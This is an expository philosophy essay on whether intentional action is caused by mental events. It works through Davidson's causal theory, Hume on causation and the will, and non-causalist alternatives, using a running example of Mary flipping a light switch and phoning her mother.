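# Is intentional action caused by mental events, or explained by reasons, agency and potentiality?

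## What is in dispute when we ask what makes a movement an action?

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. Its central question is what makes something an action, and above all an intentional action, one done on purpose. The most widely held answer today is the causal theory of action, according to which a bodily movement is an intentional action because the person's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Philosophers who hold this theory are called causalists. Their opponents explain action by the goals people pursue, by the person herself as a cause, by her knowledge of what she is doing, or by powers and ends of the kind Aristotle described.

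According to Schroeder's *Reasons and First-Person Authority*, Ludwig Wittgenstein disputed causalism in the 1930s, and his alternative, that giving someone's reasons is not a way of citing causes, was dominant in the 1960s. Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Winch and A. I. Melden all defended it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked this consensus in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the fall and rise of causalism, Davidson did the most to revive causalism, which many people now regard as an obvious truth.

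### Raising an arm

Discussions of the subject usually begin with a puzzle from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When someone raises her arm, her arm goes up. Wittgenstein asks what is left over if you subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

Something does seem to be left over, because an arm can go up without anyone raising it. A sleeper's arm may jerk upwards when she is tickled, but she has not raised it. Wittgenstein is commonly read as asking for the extra factor that is present when a person raises her arm and missing when the sleeper's arm jerks, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes this reading as contested. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already proposed that the extra factor is a desire, a volition or an act of will that causes the movement.

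Wittgenstein's remarks do not fit this reading easily. Right after posing the puzzle, he asks whether the extra thing is the kinaesthetic sensations, the feelings by which people sense their limbs moving, but he puts that suggestion in double brackets and does not pursue it. In the surrounding remarks he considers trying and wishing. He says that when he raises his arm he does not usually *try* to raise it, nor does he wish that it would go up, and that a wish is not an instrument for raising it. He also writes, in quotation marks as if someone else were speaking, that willing must be the action itself if it is not to be a kind of wishing. So some readers take the question as rhetorical. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* allows that a person who raises her arm has willed it, or intended it, or acted on a reason, and that saying so may mark a real difference. On this view,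 problems arise when philosophers treat those words as names for a mental cause that precedes or accompanies the movement.

Most of the later debate has followed the common reading anyway, if only to attack it.

### The standard story

Davidson's best-known example is more useful than the example of the arm because more happens in it. Davidson (2001) tells it in the first person in *Essays on Actions and Events*, the collection that opens with the 1963 paper, but here the agent is a woman called Mary. She comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, she also alerts a nearby burglar that someone is home.

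The causal account of what Mary does is called the standard story, after a 1992 paper by David Velleman. On this account, Mary has a desire for an end, to have the light on, and a belief about the means, that flipping the switch will turn it on. Together they cause an intention to flip the switch, which means she has settled on doing it. The intention then causes her finger to move. Causalists add that the causing must happen "in the right way", since a desire can also cause a matching movement through a freak chain of events.

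Davidson's 1963 version had no separate link for intention. He held that whoever acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the *primary reason*. The attitude need not be a considered judgement of value. His examples include moral principles, lifelong tastes, and the yen of a man who has always wanted to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, even as he gives in. Davidson at that time denied that the phrase "the intention with which" someone acts named any state or event; it only gave a fuller description of the action. He later wrote that he had been wrong about this, and that intending had come to seem to him the notion on which the others depend. Velleman's summary therefore describes a theory that Davidson started and then revised.

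### One flip of a switch, four descriptions

According to Davidson, Mary does one thing when she flips the switch, and it has four descriptions. A reason explains what she did only under some of them. She flipped the switch because she wanted to turn on the light, but that is not why she alerted the burglar, although on Davidson's view these are the same event. If a reason explained the event under every description, Mary would have alerted the burglar because she wanted to turn on the light, which is absurd. So for Davidson, a primary reason explains an action under a given description only if the agent believes that the action, *under that description*, has the feature she favours.

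Anscombe, and later Davidson, used the phrase "intentional under a description" for this idea. What Mary did is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar". It still counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one description. The jerking of the sleeper's arm is not an action because it is not intentional under any description.

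The wording has caused confusion, and Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, proposes a plainer one. She distinguishes an action, which is a particular event that happens once, from the things a person does, which the same person can do again and other people can do too. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are two things Mary did, one intentionally and the other not, and her turning on the light *was* her alerting the burglar. Hornsby thinks this differs little from Davidson's way of speaking as long as nobody confuses the event with the thing done. People do confuse them, for instance when they talk of doing things "under descriptions", as though what a person does were an event with several labels.

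The switch example also illustrates what philosophers mean by a basic action. Mary alerts the burglar by turning on the light, turns on the light by flipping the switch, and flips the switch by moving her finger. If she doesn't move her finger by doing something else, then moving it is a basic action. Davidson thought that every such chain ends with moving the body: "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Others think the chain goes one step further, to trying to move, and a few recent writers, including Michael Thompson, deny that it ends at all.

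Part of that disagreement comes from the word "by". A baseball pitcher may be unable to move her hands in quite the way she does unless she is throwing the ball, so the throw may be basic as far as her know-how goes. But she throws the ball by moving her hands, so the throw is not basic in the order of means and ends. It is basic in the order of causes if no other action of hers, such as moving her hands, causes it.

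Three more terms classify what goes on in Mary's house. The light's going on is an *event*, which happens at a particular time and is then over. Her wanting the light on is a *state*, a condition she is in for a time. Her walking across the room to the switch is, while it lasts, a *process*. She can speed up, or stop halfway when the telephone rings and never get there. The standard story mixes these categories, since desires and beliefs are states but most causalists treat the movement they cause as an event.

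The dispute also involves two kinds of causation. In event causation, one event causes another, as when the switch's closing makes the light go on. Philosophers of action extend the term to states, so Mary's wanting light can count as an event-cause of her finger's moving. In substance causation, the cause is a thing or a person. On this view, "Mary moved the switch" can be a complete account of what caused the switch to move, and we need not replace "Mary" with an event or state inside her.

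### Four questions under one name

People use "causal theory of action" for answers to several different questions, and a philosopher can accept one answer while rejecting another.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing an action is. Most since Anscombe and Davidson have said it is an event, but a growing minority say it is a process. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman think agents are causes but deny that agents cause their own actions. Eric Marcus thinks that acting intentionally just is judging that the action is to be done.

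What explains an action is a separate question. If someone asks why Mary flipped the switch, the answer might be that she wanted light, that she did it in order to read, or that the room was dark. The first answer cites a state Mary is in, the second a goal, and the third a fact about the room. Some philosophers hold that, strictly speaking, only facts like the third are reasons. Causalists can agree and say that Mary's beliefs represent such facts.

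Philosophers also dispute whether the explanation is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a standard *conception* of action from the standard *theory*. On the conception, which Anscombe and Davidson shared, action is to be understood through intentional action, which is closely tied to acting for reasons. The theory adds that reasons explain by way of mental states and events that cause the movement, and Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about this.

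A final dispute is whether action can be analysed into parts that are not themselves action. Accounts that critics call "decompositional" try to build an action out of a mental state, a causal relation and a movement, none of which is itself someone doing something. Not every causalist favours such accounts. Davidson thought the explanation of action was causal but doubted that anyone could define action in causal terms. In the introduction to his essays he concedes that the request for an analysis of agency goes unanswered there, and he takes back a 1963 footnote that had looked forward to stating sufficient conditions for intentional action.

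The main positions answer roughly as follows.

| Position | What is an action? | What explains it? | Is the explanation causal? | Can action be analysed into non-actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causalists | A bodily movement with the right mental causes | The agent's desires, beliefs and intentions | Yes, by event causation | Many say yes; Davidson doubted it |
| Teleological non-causalists | Behaviour directed at an end | The goal for which the agent acts | No; explanation by goals is a kind of its own | Not into mental causes and movements |
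| Believers in substance causation | For most, an event that the agent causes | The agent's power to bring it about; reasons may influence her | Yes, with the agent as cause | No; her causing it is irreducible |
| Followers of Anscombe | An event or process that the agent knows as her own doing | The means and ends she gives when someone asks her why | Not in the causalists' sense | No |
| Aristotelians about powers | The exercise of a capacity | The capacity, and the end it serves | Yes, if "cause" covers capacities and ends | Generally no |

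The rows simplify these positions. Among believers in substance causation, Roderick Chisholm took the human agent to be an unusual sort of cause, while Erasmus Mayr tries to show that she causes things much as other substances in nature do. Anscombe's followers do use the word "cause", but for what medieval philosophers called a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. They disagree about whether the agent's knowledge also produces her movements. The Aristotelian row depends on an even wider use of the word. Aristotle called the builder's craft a cause of the house, and he counted the end for which something happens, its "final cause", as a cause too. No row covers volitionists such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann, who trace every action to an act of will that nothing causes.

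### Causal explanation without a chain of mental events

Hornsby's position shows that someone can find reasons explanations causal without accepting the standard story's sequence of desire, belief, intention and movement, though the table may suggest otherwise. She distinguishes two theses in Davidson's paper that readers often treat as one. The first is that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation, and the second is that reasons are causes. She accepts the first because of Davidson's own argument, but doubts the second.

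Hornsby gives the example of Mary and Jane, who each deliberately fail to answer a question. Both think the question is stupid, and both favour leaving stupid questions unanswered. But only Mary keeps quiet because the question is stupid. Jane keeps quiet because Jack is present, and for reasons of her own she never joins a discussion when he is there. Mary's opinion of the question made a difference to what she did, while Jane's made none. Hornsby takes making a difference to be a causal notion, so the "because" in Mary's case is causal. Yet there seems to be no event of Mary's not answering. Hornsby counts something as an event only if it triggers another event or another event triggers it, and a silence of this sort meets neither condition. The explanation is causal even though there is no event for a reason to have caused.

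Even where there is an event, as with the light switch, Hornsby finds it hard to say which reason is supposed to be its cause. Suppose Mary wants enough light to read by. She moves her finger to flip the switch, and she flips the switch to turn on the lamp. She does these different things for different reasons, though on Davidson's count there is only one event. A single cause of that event would have to combine her wanting to read with her thinking that the lamp was bright enough, that the switch worked the lamp, and that she could work the switch with her finger, among other things. Hornsby sees no need to believe in such a combined cause. It can be true as a causal explanation that Mary flipped the switch because she wanted light to read by, without an event of wanting having caused an event of intending that then caused her finger to move.

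## What did Hume say about causes in the mind?

Whether Hornsby is right to doubt the standard story depends partly on what it takes for one event to cause another. Later philosophers have mostly built on or attacked the answer that the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and revised in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume meant his answer to cover motives as well as physical objects such as billiard balls.

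### Two definitions of a cause

Hume holds that our ideas copy things we have sensed or felt, which he calls impressions. So to find out what we mean when we say that a cause *must* produce its effect, he looks for the impression that our idea of necessity copies. When one billiard ball strikes another, he finds that the balls touch and that the first moves before the second. In *Of knowledge* and the sections that follow it, he calls these relations contiguity and priority. They are not enough for causation, since one thing can be next to another and earlier than it without causing it. Hume thinks causation also requires a necessary connexion, but he cannot find one by observing the balls.

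Further collisions don't reveal it either, because each is just like the last. But after enough of them, seeing the first ball move leads the observer by habit to expect the second to move, and he feels his mind make this transition. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, the central section of the *Treatise* on this subject, Hume takes that feeling to be the missing impression and concludes that necessity "exists in the mind, not in objects".

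He then gives two definitions of a cause. In both, a cause comes before its effect and is contiguous to it. The first adds that all objects like the cause stand in the same relations to objects like the effect. The second adds that the idea of the cause leads an observer's mind to form the idea of the effect, and an impression of the cause leads it to form a livelier idea of the effect. The definitions don't always cover the same cases. A regularity that nobody has noticed satisfies only the first. An observer who has seen an unrepresentative sample may pass by habit from one thing to another that doesn't regularly follow it, which satisfies only the second.

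In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the *Enquiry*'s version, Hume keeps both definitions but drops contiguity, which helps when the cause is a desire, because it is hard to say what a desire touches. He also adds, as if he were only rephrasing, the different claim that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Even if every event of one kind is followed by an event of another kind, the second event might still have happened without the first, because something else might have caused it.

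Both works also treat cause and effect as distinct existences, so we can conceive of either without the other. We can imagine the second billiard ball staying put when the first hits it. In *Of liberty and necessity*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume says that causes and effects are as separate as any two things in nature. On this view, wanting to raise one's arm is distinct from the arm's rising. Wittgenstein's followers later used this requirement against causalism, arguing that the meaning of a motive ties it too closely to its action for the motive to cause the action.

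### Do we feel the will at work?

Someone might object to Hume that we don't have to watch billiard balls to find power, because we feel it whenever we move an arm. Wood (2014), in *Hume and the Metaphysics of Agency*, observes that Hume hardly mentions this objection in the first book of the *Treatise* but discusses it for three and a half pages in the *Enquiry*.

Hume uses "the will" to mean only the impression we feel when we knowingly start a new bodily motion or a new thought. He grants that we are aware that the motion follows the willing, but denies that we are aware of anything in the willing that makes it follow. He argues that if we were conscious of such a power, we would know how it produced its effect, and that three facts show we don't.

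Hume said that we have no idea how mind and body are united. If we could move mountains or steer the planets by a secret wish, he argued, that would be no harder to understand than how we move an arm.

We also learned by experience that the will can move the tongue and the fingers but not the heart or the liver, and we can't explain why. When a man whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it, he is as conscious of power over his arm as a healthy man is. But the paralysed man has no such power, and Hume assumes that consciousness doesn't deceive, so he concludes that neither man is conscious of a power.

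Finally, Hume says we learn from anatomy that the will doesn't act directly on the arm. It acts through muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", the fluid that physiologists of the time believed ran through the nerves. When a person wills her arm to rise, the immediate result is some event in her body that she neither intended nor knows about, and several more follow before the arm moves. Hume asks how she could feel a power to move her arm when her only direct power is over something she may never have heard of.

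Hume thinks the same goes for thoughts. When we call up an idea, it appears, but we don't know enough about the soul or ideas to see how one could produce the other. We have less control over our feelings than over our ideas, and we can't say why. We also control our thoughts better in the morning than in the evening, and when fasting than after a full meal. In a note, he considers whether the feeling of effort might be the impression of power. He objects that we ascribe power even where nobody strains, as in ordinary thinking and moving, and that we can't tell from the feeling beforehand what will follow it.

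Edward Craig has objected that these arguments set too high a standard, since a person might feel a power without understanding how it works. Wood replies that Hume's target is the claim that our whole concept of causation comes from willing. For that claim to be true, he says, the feeling would have to let us infer the effect before any experience of it. The reply works against philosophers such as Nicolas Malebranche, who thought that the mind sees a true cause's effect as necessary. It has less force against anyone who thinks powers are real but we learn what they do by trying them.

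Critics have also called the paralysis case a fiction, and Wood defends it well. Arnold Geulincx, a seventeenth-century philosopher, had already described a man who wakes with a paralysed arm, tries to reach for his shirt and is conscious of doing just what he did on other mornings. Locke and Descartes used similar cases. These cases make it plausible that someone can will a movement that doesn't happen. But some critics, following Anscombe, deny that there are two events, a willing and an action, when the arm *does* go up. The paralysis case doesn't refute them, because what is left when an action fails needn't be a component of every action that succeeds.

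### The prisoner and his guards

In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, the *Enquiry*'s chapter on free will, Hume argues that motives and actions have as much necessity as anything in matter, if all we know of necessity is that similar events follow similar events and that we infer one from the other. People in every age have acted from ambition, avarice, friendship and public spirit, and we constantly rely on this. A man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon doesn't expect to find it there an hour later, any more than he expects it to fly away.

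Hume's best example is a prisoner with neither money nor influence, who sees that the gaoler's obstinacy keeps him in as surely as the walls do. If he tries to escape, he works on the stone and iron because they are more likely to give way than the gaoler. When the guards lead him to the scaffold, he foresees his death as certainly from their loyalty as from the working of the axe. He thinks of the soldiers refusing to let him go, the executioner's act, his head leaving his body, the bleeding and then death. Some links in this chain are voluntary actions and others are physical events, but his mind feels no difference between them as it passes from one to the next.

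The example shows that we reason across motives and mechanisms with equal confidence. It shows that they are the same kind of cause only if Hume is right that causation is nothing more than regularity and inference. Samuel Clarke, a follower of Newton, had said that motives necessitate only in a figurative sense and that real necessity is like one body pushing another. Millican says in *Hume on Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that undermining this distinction was one of Hume's main aims. In *The same subject continu'd*, the companion section of the *Treatise*, Hume openly says that he leaves the accepted view of the will alone and changes only the view of matter, arguing that matter has no more necessity than everyone already grants to human conduct.

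The executioner may well feel that he could lay down the axe. Hume calls this a "false sensation" of liberty, and says that a spectator who knows someone's motives and character can usually infer what he will do. Russell, in *Hume's Lengthy Digression*, describes this as the difference between the agent's stance and the spectator's. Hume sides with the spectator, but he doesn't think this takes away any freedom worth having, since liberty in the *Enquiry* means only that we may move if we choose to move, and stay still if we choose to stay still.

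### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, that reason alone never moves the will. Reason compares ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up what he owes someone because he wants to know what sum will clear the debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, the total wouldn't move him to act. For Hume, the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason only directs it towards the means.

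Hume infers that reason can't hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason can't produce one. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thinks that when people describe reason as overcoming a passion, usually a calm passion, such as benevolence or the love of life, has overcome a violent one. A passion also can't be false, because it isn't a copy of anything. We call a passion unreasonable only when a mistaken judgement comes with it, as when someone wants a fruit he wrongly thinks is delicious or chooses means that won't work.

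Davidson pairs attitudes with beliefs and divides their roles in much the same way. But Hume also says that when he is angry he has no more reference to any other object than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. This can't be right for the wants that causalists need. Mary wants the light to be on, and if her desire were not directed at that, her belief that the switch works the light would have nothing to combine with. The causal theory can keep Hume's division between passion and belief, but it has to reject his claim that passions have no reference to other objects.

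### When the regularity fails

People with the same motive often act differently, and one person may act differently on different days. Hume attributes this to hidden causes that work against the usual ones. An obliging man may give a peevish answer because he has a toothache or hasn't eaten. Hume compares such cases to a stopped clock. A peasant can say only that the clock doesn't usually go right, while a clockmaker can find the grain of dust that stopped it.

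Millican finds this far from conclusive. Nobody can open a mind as a clockmaker opens a clock and show that every irregularity has a hidden cause, like the speck of dust in the clock. Hume also claims that motives and voluntary actions go together as regularly as any cause and effect in nature, which Millican treats as a slip. If toothache can change what a motive leads to, any strict regularity must include the state of the person's teeth as well as their motives. This matters to causalists because, if a motive could cause an action only where an exceptionless regularity linked the two, hardly any motive would cause anything.

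Hume's references to hidden springs have also left his readers divided over whether he denied that things have real powers or only that we know them. Galen Strawson defended the second reading in *The Secret Connexion* (1989). In its favour, Hume refers in the *Enquiry* to secret powers in the human body, and says in the *Treatise* that he is ready to allow qualities in objects "with which we are utterly unacquainted", which we may call powers if we like. Against it, he also says in the *Treatise* that our talk of powers in objects has no distinct meaning, and that the distinction between a power and its exercise is without foundation. Modern theories of powers depend on that distinction. Hume seems to leave room for unknown qualities but to deny that we can be talking about them when we say that a motive caused an action. If so, the dispute matters less for the explanation of action than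 for Hume's view of nature.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) he pointed out that day has followed night since the world began, though neither causes the other. He thought we most likely get the idea of active power from our conviction that we bring about our own voluntary actions. He therefore held that causes, in the strict sense, are agents, and later theories of agent causation started from this view. Reid agreed with Hume that we don't sense power and aren't directly conscious of it, and he admitted that we don't know how willing is connected with the nerves and muscles. But he denied that every idea must copy an impression. If he was right about this, Hume's three arguments show that we are ignorant of the mechanism, but not that we lack the idea of power. They also leave open whether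 our conviction of power is true.

Anscombe's objection concerns singular causation, in which one particular event causes another. In *Causality and determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, she proposes that an effect is something that *derives* from its causes, and that necessity is not part of what causality means. A doctor may know that a patient caught a disease from his brother without believing that everyone so exposed must catch it. Likewise, Mary could have flipped the switch because she wanted light even if no law connected wants of that kind with movements of that kind. Hume complained in the *Treatise* that defining a cause as something "productive of" another only gives a synonym, and "derives from" looks open to the same complaint. Still, Anscombe may be right that singular causation needs no general regularity, even if she hasn't said what causation is.

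### Counterfactuals and interventions

Suppose Mary comes home every evening wanting to read and flips the switch by the door. Perhaps she flips it because she wants to read. Or perhaps walking through the door sets off a habit, and she just happens to want to read too. The regularity is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is true.

The American philosopher David Lewis, in "Causation" (1973), took up Hume's sentence about what would have happened without the first object. On his account, we imagine the situation most like the actual one in which Mary doesn't want to read, keeping the past the same, including her walk through the door. If she would then have left the switch alone, her flipping it depends on her wanting to read, and for Lewis such dependence between distinct events is enough for causation. If the habit would have moved her finger anyway, her flipping the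 switch doesn't depend on her wanting to read in this way.

When there is a back-up motive, an action may not depend directly on the wish that caused it. Suppose Mary flipped the switch because she wished to read, but without that wish she would have wanted to look for her keys and flipped it for that reason. Lewis answers that a cause can be connected to its effect by a chain of events, each depending on the one before. Mary's wish to read led to an intention to get light for reading. If that intention had vanished at the last moment, it would have been too late for the thought of the keys to lead her to flip the switch. The flipping therefore depends on the intention, and the intention depends on the wish. Lewis had to revise the theory because of other cases, in which the back-up is cut off only when the effect occurs.

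James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), asks what would happen if someone changed the motive from outside. Mary's wanting to read causes her to flip the switch if some possible intervention on that want would change whether she flips it. The intervention must not affect the flipping by any other route, or be correlated with anything else that does. Suppose a friend spoils the ending of Mary's novel on the way home, so she no longer wants to read. If she walks in as usual and leaves the light off, her wanting to read made a difference. If the friend had instead told her that the book was in the garden, she might have hurried past the switch to fetch it, and the light staying off would not show that her wanting to read made a difference.

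Woodward's account doesn't need an exceptionless law, since the connection has to hold only over some range of changes. If a toothache stops Mary from flipping the switch one evening, that doesn't show that her wish to read never moves her. But an intervention is a kind of cause, so Woodward, unlike Hume, doesn't try to explain causation in terms of something else. He and Lewis both still require cause and effect to be distinct. If wanting to read consisted partly in flipping the switch, nobody could remove the want and then see whether the flipping still happened.

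## Does a reason explain an action only if it causes it?

Before 1963, the main argument against causalism came from Wittgenstein's followers, who built it on Hume's requirement that cause and effect be distinct. Lepore and Ludwig report in *Davidson* that Davidson came to reject anti-causalism while reading a dissertation by his student Dan Bennett, who had spent a year in England with Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire.

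Suppose that Mary, the woman with the light switch, has two reasons to phone her mother. It is her mother's birthday, and Mary wants to please her. Mary would also like to borrow her mother's car next weekend, and phoning would give her a chance to ask. She phones, but only because of the birthday. Most people on both sides accept that this can happen, though they disagree about what makes the birthday, and not the car, her reason for phoning.

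### The logical connection argument

A. I. Melden gave a well-known version of the argument in *Free Action* (1961). Applied to Mary, it goes like this:

1. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect.
2. If two things are logically distinct, we can say what one of them is without mentioning the other.
3. We can't say what Mary's wanting to phone her mother is without mentioning phoning her mother.
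4. So the want is not logically distinct from the phoning, and doesn't cause it.

The claim about wants is plausible, because if we leave out what Mary wants, we may be left with only a feeling of restlessness, which could accompany almost any want. The weak point is the claim about what we can say. Cam (1978) observes in *The Logical Connection Argument* that Melden and others started from Hume's requirement that cause and effect be distinct existences, and took it to imply that the descriptions of cause and effect must be independent too.

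Davidson denies that this follows. Whether two events are distinct does not depend on how we describe them, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by the meanings of its words, but A and B are still two events, one of which caused the other.

In another version of the argument, Melden's side held that when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we redescribe what he did as signalling, so there seems to be one event with two descriptions and no separate cause. Davidson answers that we often redescribe events by their causes. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, gives the example of a patient's pain, which we can describe as the event that the dentist's drilling caused, even though the pain is not identical with the drilling.

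Davidson also thinks wanting and doing are less closely connected than they seem. Mary can want to phone and not do it. If she does phone, her call begins at a precise moment and in a precise way, but she didn't want that call in particular, since any of an indefinite number of calls would have satisfied her.

I think this defeats the argument as Melden stated it, but two points survive. One is that nobody discovered by experiment that people tend to do what they want to do. Davidson compares explaining an action by a crude theory of wanting, on which a man who wants something will do whatever he believes will get it, to explaining that a lump dissolved because it was soluble. The solubility explanation is informative, though much less so than one that cites the lump's crystalline structure. Davidson thinks wants are richer than solubility, because they also show in feelings and in other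 actions. But he grants that the relation between desire and action isn't simply empirical, and his reply shows only that such a relation is compatible with causation.

The other is that the reply doesn't show that there are two events. Sometimes people say they did something for no reason; they just wanted to. Davidson takes them to mean that they had no reason beyond what we can infer from the fact that they did it intentionally. Here opponents can fairly ask what separate event "wanted" refers to. The birthday call is easier for him, since Mary noticed the date at breakfast, hours before she phoned.

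### What a primary reason has to contain

A primary reason, in Davidson's sense, pairs a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. Mary's primary reason for phoning her mother might be that she favours actions that please her mother and believes that phoning will do so. We rarely need to mention both. If Mary explains the call by saying "It's her birthday", we can infer the attitude and the belief.

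Di Nucci points out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that the attitude can be almost anything, so long as the belief connects it with the action under the description we want to explain. Mary's belief that a chat would please her mother helps explain why she chats. To explain why she presses the green button on her phone, we also need her belief that pressing it starts a call.

From the attitude and the belief we can construct a short argument that there is something to be said for phoning, but not that Mary should phone. Davidson calls the justification that a primary reason provides "anaemic". Ferrero explains in *Intention* that "primary" marks the pair of attitudes that actually moved the agent, which need not be the strongest reason. Mary might think that getting the car matters more and still phone because of the birthday.

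### Davidson's challenge

Davidson's positive argument depends on cases like this one. In steps:

1. Mary wants to please her mother and wants to borrow the car, and she believes that phoning would help with either.
2. Each want, together with the belief, favours phoning, and she phones.
3. Even so, she may have phoned because of the birthday and not because of the car.
4. So having a reason that favours an action, and doing the action, isn't enough for acting *for* that reason.
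5. The best account of what is missing is that wanting to please her mother caused her to phone, and wanting the car didn't.

Davidson argues that someone may do exactly what one of his reasons favours without acting on that reason. The fourth step is hard to resist. The fifth is weaker because it depends on the lack of a good alternative. Davidson calls his scheme the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative", and he challenges non-causalists to find one. To meet this challenge, according to Fritts in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, a non-causal theory must connect an agent's reasons with what she actually does, and not only with what she ought to do.

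In another of Davidson's examples, a man who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive he acted on. Mary might make the same mistake, telling herself she acted because of the birthday when she really acted because of the car. She would still know which wants she has, and causalists can say that she is mistaken about which of them caused her action.

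Davidson introduces the example to answer a different objection, that people know their own reasons without evidence but learn about causes by induction. He replies that we can be wrong about our reasons, and that a single case is sometimes enough to convince us of a causal connection. Speaks thinks this does nothing to explain how Mary could know a cause of her own action without evidence, and he seems to be right.

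### Can goals or patterns do the work?

Davidson's view became so widely accepted that Scott Sehon, quoted in Queloz (2018), calls it "a central dogma" in many circles. Sehon and Guido Löhrer's "The Davidsonian Challenge to the Non-Causalist" (2016) answers Davidson's challenge with counterfactuals about the agent's goals. We find out which goal Mary had in phoning by asking what she would have done if phoning had served only one of the two goals. She would still have phoned if her mother had already sold the car, but she wouldn't have phoned on an ordinary Sunday, even with the car available. And if she hadn't been able to get through, she would have ordered flowers, which would not have served the goal of asking for the car.

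This works well here, but less well when there is a back-up motive. Perhaps on an ordinary Sunday Mary would have started thinking about the weekend and phoned about the car anyway. She still phoned because of the birthday, though she would have phoned without it. We then have to look at details such as what she would have talked about and when she would have hung up. Lewis met the same difficulty with back-up causes, so the problem is not unique to non-causalists.

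Causalists object that something actual must make the counterfactuals true. A glass that would break if you dropped it differs in its actual structure from one that wouldn't. Likewise, if one caller would order flowers and another would try again tomorrow, the two callers must already differ in some way. Causalists say that different wants cause their calls.

A non-causalist can answer that the difference is that one of them is phoning *in order to* please her mother, and that the counterfactuals are our evidence for this. To a causalist, that repeats the fact that needed explaining. The answer is good only if facts about purposes don't reduce to facts about causes, which is a larger dispute. But the demand for a ground makes it likely only that the callers' brains differ. It doesn't show, as causalists need it to, that the difference is an event of wanting that set off the call.

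Other non-causalists appeal to the wider pattern of someone's conduct. Mary bought a card on Friday. On the phone she asks about the presents, and she rings off happily without mentioning the car. All this makes sense if she phoned because of the birthday. Davidson objects using Melden's example of a driver who is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal, knows how, and raises his arm. These circumstances show that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

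Mary's pattern is richer than the driver's, since it stretches over days. But a tactful person who wanted the car might have done all the same things and waited for a better moment to ask. Defenders of patterns can reply that her later conduct will show why she phoned, for instance if she phones again on Tuesday. The causalist will say that such conduct is evidence of why she phoned on Sunday, but that her reason for that call can't depend on what she does on Tuesday.

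Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, argues that Anscombe and von Wright had a non-causal way to distinguish the reason someone acts on from the reasons she merely has. He also argues that Davidson's own account of interpretation makes no use of the claim that reasons are causes. This is awkward for Davidson, who says in his 1970 paper "Mental Events" that we can make sense of a person's beliefs only as they fit with her other beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears. If an interpreter can find a person's reason for acting in this way, the method doesn't depend on the causal claim, though the claim may still be true of the reason the interpreter finds.

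Ginet explains an action by an intention that accompanies it but need not have caused it. While Mary dials, she intends by this very call to please her mother, and she has no such intention about the car. The account therefore correctly implies that she calls to please her mother and not because of the car. But if the intention made no difference to what her fingers were doing, it would seem to describe the call without explaining it.

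I don't think any of these proposals explains Davidson's "because" better than causation does. But they do show that we can often establish which reason someone acted on without knowing anything about causes.

### Is Mary's reason a fact about her mother?

One objection to Davidson, unrelated to Melden's, starts from how people explain their own actions. If Mary is asked why she is phoning, she will say that it is her mother's birthday. She won't mention her beliefs and desires.

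The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. Normative reasons favour an action, motivating reasons are the considerations someone acts on, and explanatory reasons explain the action. "Psychologism" is the view that motivating reasons are mental states, as Davidson's primary reasons are. It was dominant until about the end of the twentieth century and is now a minority view.

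Jonathan Dancy argues against the view that the reasons we act for are mental states, on the grounds that it must be possible to act for a good reason. Mary has a good reason to phone her mother, which is that it is her mother's birthday, so that must be the kind of thing she can act on. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, adds that if our beliefs themselves favoured acting, making them more accurate wouldn't improve our information about what we have reason to do. But it plainly does, since Mary learns more about whether to phone tonight if she checks the calendar.

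A difficulty arises when Mary is mistaken. Suppose she phones because she believes today is her mother's birthday, but it is actually tomorrow. She still phones for a reason, but the reason can't be the fact that today is her mother's birthday, because there is no such fact. Dancy accepts that something false can explain what she did, which Hieronymi finds unacceptable. Others say that Mary's reason is a false proposition, though it sounds odd to say "Her reason was that it was her mother's birthday, but it wasn't". On Alvarez's view, Mary treats a merely apparent reason as a reason. Alvarez claims that her conception gives a more unified picture of practical reasons than its rivals do.

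Causalists reply that, whether or not Mary has the date right, we can explain her call by saying that she *believed* it was her mother's birthday and wanted to please her. Davidson argued similarly in 1963 that your stepping on my toes doesn't explain my stepping on yours unless I believe you did it, and that this belief explains my action even if it is false. So a causalist can call facts "reasons" and still hold that mental states explain the action.

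Part of the objection remains. If Mary's belief explains the call when she is wrong, it seems to explain it when she is right, and then the birthday itself plays no part in the explanation. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, infers that justifying reasons would have no further role once the agent has the belief. This seems to me less worrying than it sounds. When all goes well, the birthday still plays a part, because it explains the belief, which helps explain the call.

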